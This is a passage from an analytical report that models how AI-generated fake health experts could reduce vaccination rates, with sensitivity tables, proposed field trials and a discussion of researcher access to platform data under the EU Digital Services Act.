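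B is 0.05 points of vaccination intention lost per American user if it counts only the links that Facebook's fact-checkers flagged, and 2.33 points if it also counts unflagged sceptical links. Both figures cover three months on one platform. A vaccination campaign lasts longer and people use several platforms, so the true B could be larger. But it would not grow in proportion, because people who have already been vaccinated cannot undo it.

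Both multipliers are illustrative because nobody has measured them. The table applies them to the 233 million American Facebook users in the study, so each tenth of a percentage point is 233,000 people.

| Case | B | mE × mP | Loss in points | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fringe: synthetic experts act like flagged misinformation, and its total effect grows tenfold | 0.05 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.6 million |
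| Modest: all sceptical content gains 10% in exposure and 10% in persuasion | 2.33 | 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 | 0.27 | 0.6 million |
| Severe: exposure doubles and persuasion rises by half | 2.33 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 2.6 | 6 million |

The fringe and modest cases produce nearly the same estimate, although the first assumes tenfold growth and the second growth of about a fifth. Content that few people saw in 2021 can multiply many times and still have less effect than a small change in what most people see.

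The persuasion multiplier applies to the average view, including ordinary ones, so synthetic views must be much more persuasive than ordinary views to raise it. In the severe case, half of all sceptical views are synthetic, so each would have to be twice as persuasive as an ordinary one to raise the average by half. In the modest case, only one view in 11 is synthetic, so each would have to be 2.1 times as persuasive to raise the average by 10%, unless AI also improved the posts that people write themselves.

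*Effects of antivaccine tweets on COVID-19 vaccinations, cases, and deaths* provides a check on B from Twitter. The Facebook figures imply that sceptical links lowered vaccination by about 1.3 points, or 3 million people, without any AI. The Twitter study estimates about 14,000 refusals, and its earlier version estimated 750,000. Tripling the effect of the tweets would lower vaccination by about another 0.01 points on the lower figure and 0.6 on the higher one. Twitter had a smaller audience, but that cannot explain the 200-fold gap between 3 million and 14,000. The 2.6 points in the severe case are therefore better read as close to a ceiling than as a middle estimate, although the Facebook data left out videos.

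### Adding distrust and helpful AI

The full estimate adds t, the loss through distrust of genuine advice, and subtracts g, the gain from AI that supports the advice:

total loss = B × (mE × mP − 1) × b + t − g

The earlier evidence suggests that t is about 0.1 points. A range of 0 to 0.5 allows for doubt spreading slightly from particular claims to institutions, but the loss could reach two points if doubt spread to all official advice.

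The lower end of the range for g comes from an official chatbot. If it reached 2% to 4% of adults, 30% of them were hesitant, and it raised the hesitant adults' intention to vaccinate by 8 percentage points, vaccination would rise by about 0.03 to 0.05 points. The upper end comes from general-purpose chatbots. About a third of American adults were using AI for health information in early 2026. If the hesitant people among them all had a conversation as persuasive as the one in the largest vaccine trial, g would be about 0.4. That is generous, because someone who asks a chatbot about a fever may not discuss vaccines with it.

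With t at 0.1 and g at 0.05, the total is about 0.30 points in the fringe case, 0.32 in the modest case and 2.7 in the severe case.

For AI to raise compliance overall in the modest case, g would have to exceed 0.37 points, which would take persuasive chatbot conversations with about 28% of all adults. In the severe case, chatbots could not offset the loss, because even if every hesitant adult had such a conversation, vaccination would rise by only 1.3 points, half the loss.

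The total can also change from a loss to a gain, because synthetic clips displace human-made sceptical ones. With the same t and g, this happens once the combined effect of sceptical content falls by about 4%. The woman in the earlier example, who watches 100 health clips a week, saw 14% fewer discouraging clips when only one in 24 synthetic clips discouraged vaccination. A fall of that size would raise vaccination by about 0.13 points. But the formula leaves out the supportive clips she would lose, so the true result could still be a loss.

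### Changing one input at a time

The effect of changing one input depends on the values of the others. The comparison below starts between the modest and severe cases, with exposure up by half and persuasion up by 10%, which gives a total loss of 0.90 points, or 2.1 million people. This starting point is convenient for comparing inputs, but the loss is probably higher than the most likely outcome. Each row changes one input and holds the others constant.

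| Input | Range tried | Total loss in points | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (mE) | 0.86 to 2 | −0.02 to 1.62 | 1.64 |
| Audience (B) | 0.05 to 2.33 | 0.07 to 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Persuasion (mP) | 1 to 1.33 | 0.70 to 1.35 | 0.65 |
| Distrust (t) | 0 to 0.5 | 0.80 to 1.30 | 0.50 |
| Intention to behaviour (b) | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.66 to 1.11 | 0.45 |
| Helpful AI (g) | 0 to 0.4 | 0.95 to 0.55 | 0.40 |

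The lowest value for exposure is the 14% fall in the example of the woman's clips. The highest value for persuasion assumes that each synthetic view has twice the effect of an ordinary one. If exposure rose by only 10%, the order would change, and distrust and helpful AI would move the total more than persuasion.

Clinics, employers and mandates largely determine the intention-to-behaviour ratio, so it is not specific to AI. *Declared Intention (Not) to Be Vaccinated against COVID-19, and Actual Behavior* describes a Polish survey that asked people their intentions at the start of the national programme and checked six months later whether they had been vaccinated. Almost everyone who intended to get the vaccine had received it, as had more than half of the undecided, but most of those who had said no had not. Moving a Pole from "yes" to "undecided" would therefore have lowered their chance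 of vaccination by less than 50 percentage points, and moving one from "yes" to "no" would have lowered it by about 50 points or more.

Single trials have produced more extreme ratios. *Video-based messages to reduce COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy and nudge vaccination intentions* cites a field trial in which a two-minute video raised intention but added nothing to the effect of a text reminder on vaccination. Only 21% of people chose to watch the video. In the Czech trial of doctors' opinions, behaviour changed at least as much as intention. A range from 0 to 1 would make b nearly as important as exposure, but the table uses a narrower range because the Facebook estimate and the 47 experiments pooled in 2006 were both near one half.

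### More views, or the same views with new speakers

The crux that moves the estimate most is whether synthetic content adds to the sceptical content people see or takes its place.

Some of the best evidence that synthetic media would displace other misinformation rather than add to it comes from Facebook's attempts to remove antivaccine content during COVID-19. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* reports that the company removed some of this content but overall engagement with it did not fall. If removing supply does not lower the total, adding supply may not raise it, because the number of people who want such content sets the limit. But the study also found evidence against this interpretation. Antivaccine content became more likely to appear in users' newsfeeds, and the researchers blame a system that lets motivated people spread misinformation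 through several channels, to which a fake doctor would add another.

AI displaces other sources of information. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) cites estimates that people who adopted chatbots made about 20% fewer web searches, and that Google's AI summaries cut visits to Wikipedia by about 15%. This displacement could be harmful, since the pages that lose visits may be accurate.

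Misleading AI-made images and videos already draw more than their share of attention. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) classified more than 150,000 posts on X whose images or videos volunteers had flagged as misleading. AI had made 16.3% of the images and 12.8% of the videos. Among the most popular 1% of posts, AI's share was 1.56 times as high for images and 1.25 times as high for videos, or about 25% and 16%.

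Those shares allow a rough estimate of mE. If none of the AI-made items replaced other content, they would have raised the total number of popular misleading images by about a third and of videos by about a fifth. Ordinary users who adopt AI seem to gain a similar amount of engagement. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) followed 44,936 people on LinkedIn. Those who used AI more over time got 5.6% more engagement per post and posted 10.7% more often, which together come to about 17% more total engagement. The gain in posting may have little to do with AI, because people who cut back on it also posted 4.5% more. Neither study measured health content or views.

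If exposure rose by 17% to 34% and persuasion stayed the same, the direct loss would be 0.2 to 0.4 points. That is close to the modest case, and any displacement would reduce the loss.

A platform could resolve much of this uncertainty by hiding synthetic experts from a random group of users and comparing how many sceptical clips each group sees. Suppose people see an average of 10 such clips a week, with a standard deviation of 15. About 3,500 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference of one clip, far fewer than a trial measuring vaccination itself would need. In the starting case for the table, a third of sceptical views are synthetic. If hiding them cut total sceptical views by a third, the estimate of 0.90 points would stand. If other sceptical clips fully replaced them, synthetic media would not have increased exposure, and the estimate would fall to about 0.18 points.

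Researchers could use takedowns as natural experiments even without a platform's help. When Google Korea closed 10 channels featuring fake doctors, nobody seems to have recorded whether their viewers found other fakes, turned to real doctors or watched something else.

### Fringe or mainstream

The next key question is whether synthetic experts who oppose official advice will reach ordinary people or only a small audience, as flagged misinformation did in 2021. The answer determines whether B is nearer 0.05 or 2.33.

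Most fake doctors make money by selling remedies and have little reason to risk removal by opposing a vaccine, which is consistent with the lower value. Also, X's volunteers mostly flagged real material with false captions, which requires no AI. Such material made up 60.2% of the images and 75.6% of the videos that Chrysidis and colleagues sorted.

The case for the higher value is that feeds and search results show fake doctors to people who never looked for them. A mainstream audience that sees a claim may be as easy to influence as any other. VaccineNation reports that in the first of the Facebook study's two experiments, with 8,603 Americans, a piece of vaccine misinformation had about the same effect regardless of people's prior intentions, party, age or gender.

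The number of views needed could be reached. If each view lowers intention to vaccinate by 1.5 points and 56% of that drop carries over to vaccination, a one-point fall in vaccination takes about 1.2 views per adult, or about 280 million views for 233 million adults. The 25 Instagram "doctors" that Maldita.es studied had 397 million views between them, though from people all over the world and mostly for videos about other things. Repeated views by the same person would also have less effect.

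Platforms don't publish the numbers this estimate needs. TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). This figure counts videos rather than views and doesn't separate health videos from entertainment, and it is unclear whether it covers all the synthetic content on the platform.

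The useful figure would be the number of times the average adult views synthetic experts discouraging an official measure over three months. In 2021, flagged links had about 0.04 views per person, and all sceptical links together had around two. A result near 0.04 would support the fringe case, and even a tenfold rise would mean a loss of only a quarter of a point. A result near one would support an estimated loss of most of a point.

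### Whether a fake doctor beats an ordinary post

Synthetic experts might persuade more than the headlines used to estimate B. A medical title helped the deepfake witness in the hit-and-run experiment, and daily posts could build the kind of loyalty that made Fox News hosts influential. Many fake experts could also make doctors look divided.

However, the Facebook researchers found no significant difference between headlines that seemed to come from low-quality sites and those that seemed to come from mainstream ones. A fake doctor who says that the vaccine damages the heart may therefore be about as persuasive as an anonymous post making the same claim. But a website's name under a headline is a weaker signal than a man in a white coat on a hospital ward. Labels may also reduce the audience for fakes, since Wu and colleagues cite research in which TikTok's AI labels reduced engagement with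 posts.

The missing experiment, in which a synthetic doctor, a real doctor and a synthetic layperson read the same script, would need far fewer people if it measured intention to get vaccinated instead of vaccination itself. If an ordinary post lowers intention by 1.5 points and a synthetic doctor lowers it by 3, about 11,000 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The two Facebook experiments had 18,725 participants in total, so such a trial would be large but feasible. Researchers would tell participants the truth at the end.

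Simulated readers could first narrow down the scripts. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) had simulated personas rate 2,778 claims, 2,000 of them AI-generated, for believability, trustworthiness and how likely they were to be AI-made. Such a test deceives nobody and could run in the first days of an outbreak. But its ratings show only how the simulation responds, so people would have to judge the final scripts.

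If the synthetic doctor were no more persuasive than the layperson, mP would be 1 and the estimate would fall from 0.90 points to 0.70. If the doctor were twice as persuasive, the estimate would rise to 1.35. A trial could also find the doctor less persuasive than the layperson, because viewers notice something wrong, and the estimate would then fall below 0.70.

### Distrust of genuine advice

The range for t in the table is narrow only because the evidence so far suggests small effects. If t were two points, it would change the estimate more than any other input.

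The best evidence for a large effect is that more viewers called the genuine Mitt Romney clip fake after a warning about deepfakes. Labels might do similar damage. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which people rated headlines labelled as AI-made as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by people. If a health ministry honestly labels its AI presenters, the public might therefore believe its accurate advice somewhat less.

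Most of the other experiments point to a small effect, and better teaching may avoid it altogether. According to its title, the playbook study improved people's judgement without making them cynical.

Real reminders would make a better test than polls about trust. A pharmacy chain that texts its patients about boosters could randomly select half of its next reminders and add a sentence warning that fake doctors are circulating online. If the warning reduced the one-point gain from reminders in the American trial by a tenth, uptake would be about 0.1 points lower, and the chain would need about 900,000 patients in each group to detect the difference.

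The size of that loss would be good evidence about t. If a tenth of the effect disappeared, and the same held for all official advice, t would be near two points. If the warning made no detectable difference, t would more likely be 0.1 or less. The test would also be ethical, since the warning is true and every patient would still get the reminder. It would miss the effect of seeing fakes every day for months. To measure that, researchers would need to follow the same people over time.

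### The first eleven hours

The last crux is whether health agencies and platforms answer a fake before most of its audience has seen it.

Chrysidis and colleagues found that the median time to a first Community Note on X was 11.3 hours for AI-made videos and 9.1 hours for real videos with false captions. Volunteers agreed on a note more often for AI-made videos than for the others, but for only 36% of them. In early tests, people who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the post. A later analysis of the full programme found no significant fall in engagement, probably because the notes came too late.

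Suppose a note halves the harm from every view that comes after it. If half of a video's views come before the note, the note prevents 25% of the harm. If 90% do, it prevents 5%.

Advance warnings avoid this problem. Orchinik and Rand found that a short warning about persuasive chatbots nearly halved the change in people's political views, based on the average of the percentage reductions across topics. When they pooled the results in points instead, the warning reduced the average change of about 8.4 points by about 2.1, which is closer to a quarter. The confidence interval for the 8.4 runs from 0.5 to 16.3, so neither fraction is precise.

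Agencies can also prepare their own material early. Rani and colleagues built their Hindi health video from 93 separately generated clips, starting from misinformation that doctors had described in interviews, and they plan to release the code. A ministry could choose presenters and languages for such a system now, leaving only the script to write when an outbreak begins. Li and colleagues gave some people AI help in replying to vaccine-sceptical posts. These people rated their replies more highly, whichever kind of post they were answering, and felt that the replies sounded less like them but still said what they meant.

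The pessimistic case is that none of this produces facts, which agencies lack in the first weeks of a new disease.

An agency could run a drill during an ordinary flu season to see which case is closer to the truth. It would pick false claims as they became popular and record how long it took to publish an answer in each language, and what share of the views came before that answer. If it usually answered before half the views, a g of 0.4 would be more plausible, and the total in the table would fall towards 0.55 points. If it usually answered after most of them, g would be near zero and the total would be about 0.95.

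### Getting data from the platforms

Several of these tests need data that only platforms hold. Under the Digital Services Act, researchers vetted by the authorities can request data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). Article 40(4) covers non-public data, such as how many people a recommendation system showed a video to, and Article 40(12) covers public data.

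The route has been slow. By 19 May 2026, national regulators had received 49 applications for vetted status, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reported from a conference talk that regulators had approved none of the applications for non-public data by mid-September. Platforms must also publish catalogues of the data they hold, but these are still superficial, so researchers have to guess what to ask for.

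*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one rejected application for TikTok data on paid political content. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and was rejected on 19 February 2026 for failing five of the seven criteria. One was proof that they were vetted researchers. They worked full-time at universities, but some of their documents were not in an official language of the authority that decided. They now advise treating an application as a legal procedure and involving a university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

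That decision took 114 days. A virus that passes from one person to the next every five days would go through nearly 23 rounds of infection in that time. Researchers who apply after an outbreak begins will therefore get their answer after the first wave, if they get one at all. They would do better to apply now, with a request about health videos in general, which could later cover a new disease. Each platform needs its own application, and the Irish regulator decides most of them because most of the large platforms have their European base in Ireland.

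The EU's Digital Services Act now covers more of the problem. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that in August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines and Reddit to its list of very large platforms. Researchers could therefore ask how many Europeans consulted ChatGPT about a vaccine, which bears directly on g. But the act covers only risks in the EU, so it offers little to someone studying Ebola rumours in Congo. Britain has no equivalent yet. Gardener (2026) summarises an expert group's conclusion, in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, that researchers there still face significant barriers to getting such data, including in public health.

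Volunteers can supply some of the data that platforms withhold. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) describes data donation, in which people download the data that companies hold about them and choose which parts to give to a study. The data can cover several services, and researchers can link them to survey answers from the same person. With consent, they could presumably also link vaccination records. They could then see whether a person who saw a fake doctor online in March kept her vaccination appointment in June, which no platform could do alone.

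Donation is biased here because people who distrust officials and scientists are the least likely to hand over their viewing history. A company's download may also leave out clips that a feed showed briefly. If researchers recruited a panel before an emergency, they could at least measure the first problem by comparing its members' vaccination rate with the national one. The panel would also record what people watched before the outbreak, which researchers need to answer the displacement question and cannot reconstruct afterwards.

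The experiments also need to be set up in advance. An ethics committee can approve a script about an unnamed respiratory virus, and a pharmacy chain or platform can sign an agreement that takes effect when the WHO declares an emergency. Researchers would then only need to add the name of the disease and the current advice. The pharmacy test could run with next winter's flu reminders, without waiting for an outbreak.
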